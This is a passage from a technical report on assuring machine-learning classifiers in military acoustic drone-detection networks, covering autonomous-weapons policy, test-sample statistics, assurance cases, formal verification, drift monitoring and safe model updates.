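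Operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this does not mean manual control of each shot, and that the government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term. The weapon's display must also be readily understandable and show the system's status clearly, though a screen that shows only a label and a confidence score might meet that requirement.

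A weapon that has passed senior review must be reviewed again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change beyond what the original approval covered. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Congress must now be notified of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes.

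The second row of the table does not show that experts disagree about what counts as a weapon system. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn treat software that recommends targets to commanders as decision support, not as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover any software that can select and engage targets without an operator, including software that combines sensor feeds and commands weapons.

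Under the CSIS definition, a fusion node would itself be an autonomous weapon if it assigned drones to guns as targets and ordered the guns to fire, but not if it only drew tracks on a map. This seems the better boundary for a sensor network, because a wrong label causes harm through the fusion node, whichever gun fires. But it would not cover the individual microphones, whose classifiers would still need their own rules.

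### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No revised text seems to be public as of early December. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, published after the order, still gives January 2023 as the date of the last update. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

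The new text has to be consistent with the memorandum, which calls for faster adoption, the removal of unnecessary barriers, and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. JSP 936 requires only safe behaviour outside those conditions. A microphone that abstains from classifying unfamiliar sounds could therefore satisfy the British rule without meeting the American definition.

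Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This affects anyone who buys sensors with a support contract, because the supplier would presumably need permission before sending new model weights to thousands of nodes.

The memorandum also ordered standardised methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security within 120 days, by 3 October. The methods went first to White House officials for review and are to be published only "where appropriate". They could fill some gaps in the present rules, although parts may be classified.

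Other orders encourage speed. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November that requires officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Congress may move in the opposite direction. Horowitz and Kahn write that the Senate's draft defence bill contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

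### NATO and the European Union

The UK Ministry of Defence describes its AI principles as closely aligned with NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI. In 2024 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, and the ministry called the details of ethical and technical interoperability "a live discussion". A common certificate would be useful in a coalition network, where one country's fusion node combines labels from another country's sensors. At present the country that runs the fusion node has to examine the evidence for each sensor itself or trust an ally's assessment.

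The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so each member's defence ministry sets its own requirements. The European Defence Agency can support joint work on trustworthy AI, but it cannot impose rules on the ministries. Some civil guidance may affect military sensors indirectly. The material that the Military Aviation Authority lists for applicants to consult includes the EU aviation safety agency's guidance on machine learning and a process standard that the aviation industry is developing.

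### Gaps in the rules

Defence ministries have good reason not to set a universal error limit, since a limit suitable for sounding a siren would be wrong for firing a gun. It is harder to justify letting programmes state no limit, or state one without the base rate and number of nodes to which it applies.

The rules also suit a single product better than a network. If Sky Fortress took a year to grow from its 2024 size to its mid-2025 size, it gained roughly a dozen nodes a day. No army could repeat a full operational test for each new node, and neither JSP 936 nor the American texts specify how many nodes can be added or given new software before the old test results become invalid.

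Defence ministries also do not require anyone to measure whether nodes make the same mistakes. The American manual comes closest, because it requires testers to consider the combined outcomes of several models. Nodes that each pass their own test can still make the same errors, and only a test that records all the nodes on the same events would reveal this.

The table compares the texts on the points that matter most for a sensor network. Its entries for JSP 936 draw on the chapters on the AI lifecycle, safety, security, suppliers and assurance, which contain most of that document's technical rules.

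| Point | JSP 936 | DoDM 5000.101 | Directive 3000.09 | UK aviation notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Mixture of "must" and "should" | Mostly binding | Binding for weapons | Guidance |
| Sensor that only warns | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered only if it affects aircraft or air traffic equipment |
| Highest acceptable miss or false alarm rate | No figure; the risk owner judges the evidence | No figure; each programme sets its measures | No figure; "acceptable levels" | No figure; each system must have targets |
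| Minimum amount of test data | None | None | None | None |
| Behaviour on novel inputs | Must be safe outside the ODD; no required detection rate | Independent test set includes unfamiliar examples; no required detection rate | Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy | Design should limit the harm |
| Nodes that join, leave or change | Tests after model updates and major hardware changes; no rule for the network's make-up | New sensors and feeds can require re-evaluation; no fixed trigger | New senior review after substantial changes, for weapons that need one | Models should stay fixed at first |
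| Errors that nodes share | No required measurement | Combined outcomes of models count; no required measurement of shared errors | No rule | No rule |
| Share of compromised nodes that the network must withstand | None | None | None | None |

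## How much evidence is enough to trust a classifier before it is fielded?

British and American rules require tests before fielding but set no minimum number of trials. Statisticians can calculate a minimum once someone has decided what error rate is acceptable and how confident they want to be that the classifier meets it.

### How many trials a claim takes

Suppose a supplier wants to claim that a classifier's error rate is below *p*. If the true rate were *p* or higher, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error would be at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The supplier can make the claim with 95% confidence if this chance is no more than 5%:

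(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Claimed error rate | Trials needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small error rates, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p*. At 95% confidence, a classifier that isn't good enough would pass such a test at most one time in 20. One error raises the first figure from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. Classifiers on small sensors make far more errors than that, so testers usually estimate a rate instead. If the invented node detects 90 of 100 drones, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 82% and 95%.

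False alarms are easier to test for than misses because harmless events occur without being staged. On a quiet night, an alarm is right at least half the time only if the false alarm rate is about 0.09% or less. Establishing that takes about 3,300 harmless events without a false alarm, which one node collects in about a month at 100 events a day. To establish a missed-drone rate below 0.1%, someone has to fly a drone past the sensor 2,995 times without a miss, which takes 150 days at 20 passes a day.

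### Trials that do not count

The formula requires independent trials, and clips of one lorry on one afternoon are not independent. They have the same engine, road surface, wind and microphone, so a classifier that gets the first clip right will probably get the rest right too. In the extreme case, the classifier gets all clips from one drive right or all of them wrong, so 300 clips from ten drives count as ten trials, and a perfect score rules out only error rates above 26%. If all 300 come from a single drive, they count as one trial, and a perfect score rules out only error rates above 95%.

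A buyer therefore needs to know how many separate days, sites, vehicles and microphones the recordings cover. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States recommend that assessors check how developers divided their data by time and place. They rate access to the training and evaluation data as critical for judging performance, and documentation as only a medium priority. They also want assessors who are independent of the developers and whose careers cannot suffer for an unwelcome finding.

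The trials must also use the same mix of inputs that the classifier will meet in the field, and an enemy can change that mix on purpose. Suppose a classifier always misses a drone that glides the last kilometre with its engine off, and one test pass in 10,000 includes such a glide. A test of 2,995 passes has a 74% chance of including none, and the supplier could then honestly claim a miss rate below 0.1%. Once the enemy discovers the gap, it can make every drone glide in, and the classifier will miss them all. Random testing can show that such weak spots are rare among the test inputs, but not how often an enemy will exploit them.

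### Weighting errors by expected use

Even without an enemy, one classifier can have several valid error rates. Suppose the hypothetical node misses a different share of drones in each of four conditions, and the weather changes how often each condition occurs.

| Condition | Drones missed | Share of passes in summer | Share of passes in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, near | 4% | 50% | 20% |
| Calm, far | 10% | 20% | 20% |
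| Windy, near | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Windy, far | 40% | 10% | 30% |

Multiplying the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share and adding the results gives an overall miss rate of 10% in summer and about 18% in winter. Engineers call the list of shares an operational profile. An enemy who attacks only in high wind and stays far from the microphones raises the overall rate to 40%, so a buyer who expects this should ask for the miss rate in the worst condition. Each condition then needs its own trials, and 299 passes for each of the 240 combinations of season, wind, drone and distance in the previous section would total 71,760.

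Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, applied the same sum to many thousands of conditions at once. They divided the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculated

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

where λ is the probability of misclassifying the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell. To choose the cell size, they measured the smallest distance between two examples with different labels and made the cells smaller than that, so that each should contain only one kind of object. They estimated Opᵢ from how densely the recorded examples lay around the cell. This step needs no labels, so an army could use raw recordings from its own sites. For λᵢ, they generated random inputs within the cell and counted the wrong answers.

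They tried the method on three sets of artificial points in a square and, in a simplified form, on two standard sets of images.

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Weighted by expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from an industry challenge | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
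| Small colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The estimate for the photographs is nearly three times the test error because small random changes to a picture often made the network mislabel it. An ordinary test runs each picture once, so it doesn't detect these errors. For the digits, weighting mattered most because inputs from many of the fragile cells would be rare.

The result for the sparse points is less reassuring, because the weighted figure is ten times lower than the test error, even though both estimate the same thing if the test points are typical of future ones. The cause is probably how the method treats cells that contain no recorded example. Nobody knows the true label there, so Zhao and colleagues treat the label that the classifier gives most often as correct. If the classifier calls nearly every sound in such a cell a motorcycle, the method records few errors,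 even if the sounds come from a drone.

This assumes that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. They also assume that the data represent future use, that the smallest distance between classes can be estimated from the data, that each cell has one true label, that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Wind noise is unlikely to be spread evenly. The published margins also look too narrow. For the first set of points, the upper limit of 0.49% fits the formula only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the limit should be about 0.88%.

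The image tests have no upper limit and covered only the most heavily weighted cells. Even so, the 23,000 cells for the photographs took 6.74 seconds each, about 43 hours in total. A plain test on representative recordings is still better evidence of the average error rate. The cell method is useful for finding fragile regions and ranking them by how much they matter in use.

Ranking also helps testers use their time well. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers may waste their budget on inputs that fool the classifier but are unrealistic or very rare in operation. An army would have to include the enemy's likely tricks in the operational profile, however rare they are in peacetime recordings.

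*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a longer study, extended the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Training the robot's network against adversarial inputs cut its mean average precision, a score for detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

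### From test results to an argument

Test results do not explain why they should apply to next winter or to a different processor. An assurance case has to supply those reasons. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a method for building one. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

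1. Decide what the wider system requires of the learned component.
2. Turn this into measurable requirements.
3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on data that its developers have not used.
6. Deploy it and test it on the real hardware.

Each stage of AMLAS has a template for its part of the argument, with blanks for a particular system's claims and evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, reports that the process produces 34 items of evidence.

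*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. It starts from how many signs a careful human driver might miss per 1,000 miles, then allows for how many signs the car will pass and how many video frames will show each one. The resulting requirement is to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and another requirement limits false detections to 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that still permits a false detection about every three seconds, so later software has to wait for the same result in several frames. A requirement for a microphone must likewise specify whether its rate applies to a two-second clip or to a whole drone pass.

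*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and Donnell, 2023) covers the closest published example to a drone sensor, a wildfire detector on a small satellite. The detector's classifier raises alerts, and the safety argument centres on two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. In the April 2026 talk *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, Murali, a safety engineer at Thales, aligned the assurance of naval cameras with AMLAS and made it stricter as the system's autonomy increased.

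These examples are evidence that engineers can follow the method, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues list open questions, including how to set precise safety metrics and justify the choice of data.

### A case for a node that may only turn a camera

Suppose a base has 20 of the invented nodes and one camera. An alarm may turn the camera towards a sound for ten seconds, but nothing else. The top claim is that, within the ODD, the camera turns towards at least 80% of approaching drones.

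The ODD covers five named types of petrol-engined drone within one kilometre of a node, over farmland, in wind below 8 metres a second, with one model of microphone four metres above the ground. It excludes small electric drones, which the microphones may not pick up until too late.

Dong and colleagues derive the component figures needed for the top claim with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to component failures. The camera fails to turn towards a drone if the node misses the drone, the camera is busy with a false alarm, or the link is down. If the node detects at least 83% of drones, the camera is free at least 98% of the time and the link works at least 99% of the time, the camera will turn towards at least 0.83 × 0.98 × 0.99 of drones, or just over 80%.

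| Supporting claim | Invented evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The node detects at least 83% of drones | It detected 90 in 100 passes, flown two a day on 50 days across the year | The pilots did not try to hide |
| Its false alarm rate is below 8% | It raised 15 false alarms on 300 separate harmless events | A new road may bring new sounds |
| The link works 99% of the time | The base logged it for a year | An enemy may jam it during an attack |
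| The data suit the ODD | Recordings cover each drone, distance and wind speed with the same microphone, and labels come from the drones' position logs | The enemy may fly something else |
| The model on the node performs like the one in the tests | Testers ran the compressed model on the node's own processor | Later batches may have different parts |
| An alarm can only turn the camera | Inspectors read and tested the program that passes on commands | A later upgrade may add a connection |

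If the false alarm claim holds, the camera will be free enough. With 100 events a day at each of 20 nodes, a false alarm rate of 8% would produce 160 false alarms, which would occupy the camera for about 27 minutes, or just under 2% of the day. Each of the first three claims may have up to a 5% chance of being too optimistic. These chances could add up to 15%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 85%, not 95%.

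AMLAS uses verification data to find faults, so Paterson and colleagues want it to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as fog with a half-hidden sign. The error rate on test recordings chosen this way is not the rate in normal use. To estimate that rate, the base needs a second, representative set of recordings or has to reweight the results by the operational profile.

The weakest part of the assurance case is the claim that the data suit the operational design domain (ODD). Flying more passes with the same five drone types would narrow the statistical margin but provide no evidence about a sixth. The base can withhold each type from training in turn, as in tests for novel inputs, and report how far detection of that type falls. Even then, the top claim should cover only the named types. This gap is tolerable for a sensor that only turns a camera, as long as the base keeps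 its existing radar and sentries. If the base withdraws them because it now has microphones, missed drones matter more and the assurance case no longer holds.

### How the permitted output changes the test

The same classifier would need much stronger evidence if its alarm fired a gun. In the earlier example, firing was justified only if an alarm was at least 90% likely to be real. On a quiet night, with a detection rate of 90%, this requires a false alarm rate of about 0.01%. Demonstrating that rate takes 29,956 independent harmless events with no false alarms, compared with 300 events and 15 false alarms for the camera. Disconnecting the gun makes this part of the test about 100 times smaller. It also means the supplier doesn't have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.01%.

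Requiring a second sensor to agree can also reduce the number of test events. If the microphone's false alarm rate is below 8% and a camera's is below 0.1%, and their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm on fewer than 0.008% of harmless events. Testing the two sensors separately takes about 3,300 events instead of 30,000. But this reduction depends entirely on the errors being independent. If a neighbour's model aircraft accounts for one harmless event in 5,000 and sets off both sensors, the combined rate is at least 0.02%, twice the limit. To rule this out by testing alone, the base would have to record both sensors on the same 29,956 events.

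Hawkins and colleagues allow for such arrangements in the first stage of AMLAS. Engineers may set a lighter requirement for the learned component if a component without machine learning provides redundancy. They may also rely on a person as a fallback, but they have to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too easily. For example, a guard who sees the camera swing towards a bird may already expect to see a drone.

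Engineers have to build the system to prevent anyone from using the alarms for aiming, because a ban in the manual would not stop them. A safety monitor like the one in the previous section can do this by sending commands only to the camera. The monitor does not change the number of passes needed to support a detection rate.

### A network that changes every week

Paterson and colleagues repeat the deployment stage whenever engineers update a component. This is manageable for one product, but not for a network whose nodes come from many makers and change weekly. A trial of 299 drone passes takes 15 days at 20 passes a day, by which time the network has changed twice.

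Part of the solution is to treat each type of node as a product, defined by its hardware, mounting and software version, so that a new software version makes a new type. The maker can establish the type's detection rate, false alarm rate and calibration within a stated ODD, and how it behaves when the link fails. Once the type is approved, each added node needs only a check that it is of that type and stands in suitable conditions.

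Paterson and colleagues cite work by Burton and others on a contract-based approach, which suits this division. A contract states what a component guarantees and under which assumptions. An acoustic node's contract might guarantee 83% detection in wind below 8 metres a second if the microphone is four metres up. The argument for the network uses only the contracts, so engineers can replace a node with another that meets the same contract without rewriting the whole argument.

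Some claims cannot be made about a single node. The total number of false alarms a day depends on how many nodes there are and how the fusion node combines their outputs. Gaps in coverage depend on where the nodes are placed, and the time from first sound to siren depends on the communication links. The network's tolerance of lost or compromised nodes depends on which neighbours remain. Most importantly, a contract with one maker cannot guarantee that its node will avoid the mistakes made by another maker's node, because shared errors depend on both nodes.

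A bank of recordings would let engineers test how often different types of node fail together. When a new type arrives, they could run its model on the same stored events as every other type and count the shared failures. A bank of 3,000 ten-second recordings lasts just over eight hours, so a weekly test is practical. With 12 types, a group of three neighbours can have 364 combinations of types, and the stored answers are enough to check them all without further flights. However, replaying a file bypasses the new node's microphone, and a radar cannot use sound recordings. A new kind of sensor has to stand beside the existing ones and record new events with them.

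The top claim for such a network should therefore describe an allowed range of networks instead of one list of nodes. It might require at least three working nodes of two approved types within range of every point on the approach, with two types counting as one if they share too many errors. These figures are illustrative, and engineers would have to justify the figures for a real network by testing. They can check a weekly change against the limits in minutes, and a change that falls outside them needs a new argument. AMLAS does not provide this network-level part, since Hawkins and colleagues limit its scope to the learned component and expect engineers to combine it with other standards.

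### What simulation and synthetic data add

Real tests can rarely cover every condition. In the stop-sign example, too few images showed heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones. An acoustic team can mix a clean drone recording with recorded wind, traffic or generator noise at any loudness, and so find weaknesses before paying for a test flight.

Such mixtures should not go into the formula as if each were a new trial. Ten thousand mixtures of 20 drone recordings with 50 backgrounds still contain only 20 drones and 50 backgrounds. They can show how the classifier responds to those combinations, but they provide little evidence about how it would respond to a twenty-first drone. Mixing also leaves out effects such as wind bending the sound on its way to the microphone, unless somebody models them.

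Dong and colleagues would treat simulation as evidence only if its level of realism is justified, it covers a sufficiently wide range of scenarios and it is checked against at least some real tests. For a drone sensor, testers could fly 50 of the simulated passes for real. If the simulator predicts 90% detection but the sensor achieves only 70% in flight, there is little reason to trust the simulator's results for untested conditions. Even if the two matched in calm weather, that would not validate the simulator for storms.

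Simulation gives better evidence about the system around the classifier. The wildfire team ran its classifier on the intended hardware and fed it simulated scenarios, according to the University of York's *Assuring autonomy in space*. A similar test for an acoustic network could replay a raid through real nodes and radios to check whether the processors keep up and the siren sounds in time.

### What formal verification can prove

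Testing checks some inputs, whereas formal verification proves a statement about all inputs in a defined range. For a classifier, the statement is usually that no change smaller than ε to a particular recording will alter its label. In the earlier example of an attack on a spectrogram, "drone" led "motorcycle" by 1.84, and each of 10,000 numbers could change the lead by 0.01 per unit. If every number changes by up to ε, the lead shrinks by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × ε, or 100ε, so the label is safe for any ε below 0.0184.

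This sum is exact only if the slopes stay constant. In a real network, the slopes change because many units switch on or off as the input changes. Verification tools therefore calculate upper and lower bounds for each layer in turn. If the lower bound on the score for "drone" is above the upper bound for "motorcycle", the proof is complete. If the ranges overlap, the tool can split the problem into two cases, one with a given unit on and one with it off, and try again. Each further unit can double the number of cases, so thirty undecided units can produce about a billion.

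An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools using common file formats and equal-cost hardware. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), on the round held in Lisbon in 2026, describes the goal as comparing the tools' speed and the size of problem they can handle. A good result is therefore no evidence that a particular network suits its task.

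Network size still limits verification. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the techniques did not scale to the networks used in many industrial applications. The small models on sensor nodes should be easier to verify than most, which is a reason to keep them small.

A proof is also more useful if its range corresponds to a physical quantity. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that can prove that fog up to a certain density will not change the label of any image in the verification set. The equivalent for a microphone would be a proof that a given recording of wind, at any loudness up to a set limit, cannot make the classifier label a drone as a motorcycle. The proof would not cover other recordings of wind.

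As with randomised smoothing, a stable label may still be wrong. Dong and colleagues suggest combining proofs of stability with their reliability estimate by using the proven part of each cell and cautiously counting the rest as errors.

They also argue that knowing the share of bad inputs is usually more useful in practice than proving there are none, because every application accepts some risk. That is reasonable for wind and traffic, which do not target the classifier's weak points. Against an enemy who does, a proof has an advantage over any number of random trials, because it covers every input within ε of an existing recording, including any the enemy might choose.

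## How is trust kept up once the sensors are deployed and the models change?

The tests in an assurance case apply to one version of a model under the conditions in which it was tested. After deployment, the weather and the enemy's drones change, and engineers retrain the models to keep up. Testers on a range know when each drone passed and can count the misses, but nobody has that record in the field. A gun crew that responds to an alert and finds no drone can report a false alarm, but if every node misses a drone, there is no evidence of the miss until the drone explodes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar problem in commercial software, where feedback on recent predictions is often late or incomplete.

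### Signs of trouble that need no labels

Engineers can still watch for changes that often accompany errors.

| What to watch | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness and pitch of incoming sound | A blocked microphone, a new road, a change of season | A new drone too rare to alter the averages |
| Confidence | More sounds that fall between two classes | Confident mistakes |
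| Abstention rate | A surge of unfamiliar sounds | New objects with ordinary novelty scores |
| Disagreement between neighbouring nodes | A faulty or compromised node | Mistakes that all the nodes make |
| People listening to stored clips | Wrong labels, including missed drones | Sounds too faint for the listener, and rare misses |
| Flights by test drones | A fall in the detection rate | Drone types that the army does not own |

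Only the methods in the last two rows measure errors directly. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that comparing data distributions requires no labels but may detect shifts that do not affect performance.

A common drift test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares two sets of numbers, such as a node's confidence values during acceptance testing and its values yesterday. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found that applying such tests to a classifier's outputs worked best across the image shifts they tried. The test statistic is

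Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)| over all values z,

where F(z) is the share of values at or below z. Suppose each set has 100 events.

| Confidence at or below | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | 10% | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Yesterday | 18% | 34% | 58% | 80% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 8 | 14 | 23 | 20 |

If the gap is widest at 0.80, Z is 0.23. For sets of *n* and *m* events, the cut-off at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*)), which is 0.19 here. Z is above this cut-off, so the test flags a change.

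Even when nothing has changed, the test raises a flag 5% of the time, so a network of 14,000 nodes that each ran it daily would get about 700 false flags a day. Raising the cut-off to 0.36 would cut this to about one every 20 days across the whole network, but the test would then miss the change in the example. The formula also assumes independent events, so a lorry that idles beside a node for an hour can cause a false flag.

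A more serious weakness is that the test mostly measures the background. If one event in 1,000 is a drone, even a complete change in how the node responds to drones can change Z by at most 0.001. Detecting a difference that small takes about 3.7 million events in each set, which one node would need a century to record. The whole network could record that many in three days, but a test that sensitive would also flag trivial changes in traffic. A drift test can therefore detect changes in a node's surroundings, but it gives almost no warning that the node has begun to miss drones.

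A node with little memory can run a cumulative sum instead, as *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes. For each new value, the node takes the amount above the normal average, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to a running total, which is never allowed to fall below zero. A small but lasting change pushes the total past a limit, and the node stores only one number for each direction of change.

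*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor meant to flag only the changes that make a model less accurate. The model is a network whose last layer has a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. The monitor draws many versions of that layer and measures how often each disagrees with the network's average prediction. It raises a flag if the largest disagreement is higher than in 90% of samples of familiar data. It needs neither the training data nor any retraining, so it could run on a node.

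With 50 photographs from a source that lowered the classifier's accuracy, the monitor raised a flag 74% of the time. A test on the classifier's outputs did so 12% of the time, hardly more than the 10% expected if nothing had changed. With 10 photographs, the monitor's rate fell to 40%. On tissue images from a different hospital, it detected the change 89% of the time with 10 images and 99% with 50. It raised few flags on hospital records that changed over the years without much loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's results vary more between runs than those of some rivals. Like an ensemble, it could also miss a new drone that every version mislabels in the same way.

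### A few true labels

A small number of checked answers can correct a large number of unchecked ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label the unchecked inputs. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = apparent error on unchecked inputs + (true error − apparent error) on checked inputs,

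where "apparent" means judged by the second model's labels. If the apparent error is 12% on the unchecked clips, and the checked clips have a true error of 20% and an apparent error of 14%, the estimate is 18%. The second model can be poor without biasing the result, because the checked clips correct for its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the pictures. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images. The classifier's average error since the start of the test crossed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method, which used both the labels and the unlabelled images, raised an alarm at about step 760. A method that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800, and a method that used no true labels never did. Adding the unlabelled images therefore reduced the number of true labels needed from about 800 to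 about 760, a useful but modest saving.

If each label came from a test flight and the army flew two a day, the 160 steps between the crossing and the alarm would take 80 days. Part of this delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment, because a long run of good results offsets the recent bad ones.

Test flights can reveal a large fall in a node's detection rate much sooner if the army judges them as a batch. Suppose it flies 20 passes and investigates if the node detects 14 or fewer. A node that still detects 90% of drones would trigger an investigation about 1% of the time, and one that detects only 60% would trigger it 87% of the time. The army cannot repeat this at every node, so it has to rotate the flights among sites and node types. NSATU recommends frequent live-fire and simulated exercises to check sensor performance, but does not specify a number.

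Checking random clips by ear is a poor way to find missed drones. If one event in 1,000 is a drone and the node misses a tenth of drones, an analyst who listened to 8,640 unreported events in a day would find about one missed drone. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training another classifier to tell new data from old, and having people label the examples it most confidently calls new. This directs the listener to unusual sounds, but the resulting labels cannot be used to measure the overall error rate.

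### An update from start to finish

Suppose the enemy fits a known attack drone with a silencer, and wreckage turns up where no node raised an alarm. Engineers can use radar tracks to work out when the drone passed each node, then retrieve the stored recordings from those nodes. A ten-second clip takes up about 320 kilobytes, so they should request only the minutes when the drone was passing, plus some random samples of background sound. Collecting only clips that the old model had flagged would leave out the drones it missed.

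The labels for retraining should come from the radar, a camera or the wreckage. If engineers reuse the old model's labels, they train the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes. They also need to set aside whole flights for testing and check where each recording came from, in case someone has poisoned the data.

After the model is retrained and compressed, testers run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare the results event by event. Both versions might detect 900 of 1,000 drones, even if the new one detects 60 that the old one missed and misses 60 that the old one detected. If the newly missed drones are all of one type, the new version has a serious gap that doesn't show in the total. Testers should also add unseen recordings every time, because developers who see results from the same test each month gradually fit their models to it.

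The approving authority then signs the file with a secret key, and each node checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model is accurate. The signed file also needs a version number, or an enemy could resend an old signed model with a known weakness.

Model size matters a lot when the link is poor. At 9,600 bits a second, the 141-kilobyte vehicle classifier from Twente would take two minutes to send, and the 45-megabyte Swin network would take more than ten hours. An update that changes only the last layer might take seconds. The sender can divide the file into numbered blocks so that a node can request only the ones it missed. The node should keep the old model running until it has received and checked the whole file.

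Engineers can first run the new model silently beside the old one, if the processor can manage both, and then release it in stages. In a network of 14,000 nodes, a trial release to 1% would cover 140 nodes, which classify about 14,000 events a day. If the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 6%, these nodes would raise about 840 false alarms a day instead of 700, an increase engineers could notice quickly. Only about 14 of the daily events would be drones, so the trial would take much longer to reveal missed drones, and test flights are needed as well. The trial nodes should not be next to one another, because a bad update could then open a corridor for drones to pass through undetected.

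Each node should keep the old version of the model in memory and return to it automatically if the new one crashes. If the new version runs but is inaccurate, someone should sign the order to return, based on accuracy limits they set before the release. Returning is not always safe, because the old model still misses threats that the new one was meant to detect, such as a drone with a silencer.

### When new training erases old ability

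A network stores what it has learned about every class in the same weights. If engineers retrain it only on the silenced drone, the software adjusts those weights to reduce errors on that drone, and nothing in the calculation penalises new errors on helicopters. The network may become good at the new task and lose the old one, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The simplest remedy is to mix stored recordings into the training, so that the software minimises

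loss on new recordings + λ × loss on old recordings.

A larger λ protects old abilities more but slows adaptation. Engineers can also fine-tune only the last layers. Neither method is certain to work, so engineers still need the old test set to check that the updated model has kept its old abilities.

US Navy researchers have designed a framework for models that keep learning in use. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, eventually want to track aircraft on carrier decks by camera. Their framework contains several small networks, each with a reserve set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active weights may replace the reserve only under these conditions:

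- A human supervisor approves, unless someone has switched off that requirement.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The old weights fail the standards, or perform worse than the new ones when the system is set to maximise performance.

A monitor keeps a test set to check for forgetting, and can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down. It cannot measure accuracy on live data, so it uses substitutes such as the classifier's confidence and how closely an image resembles the training images.

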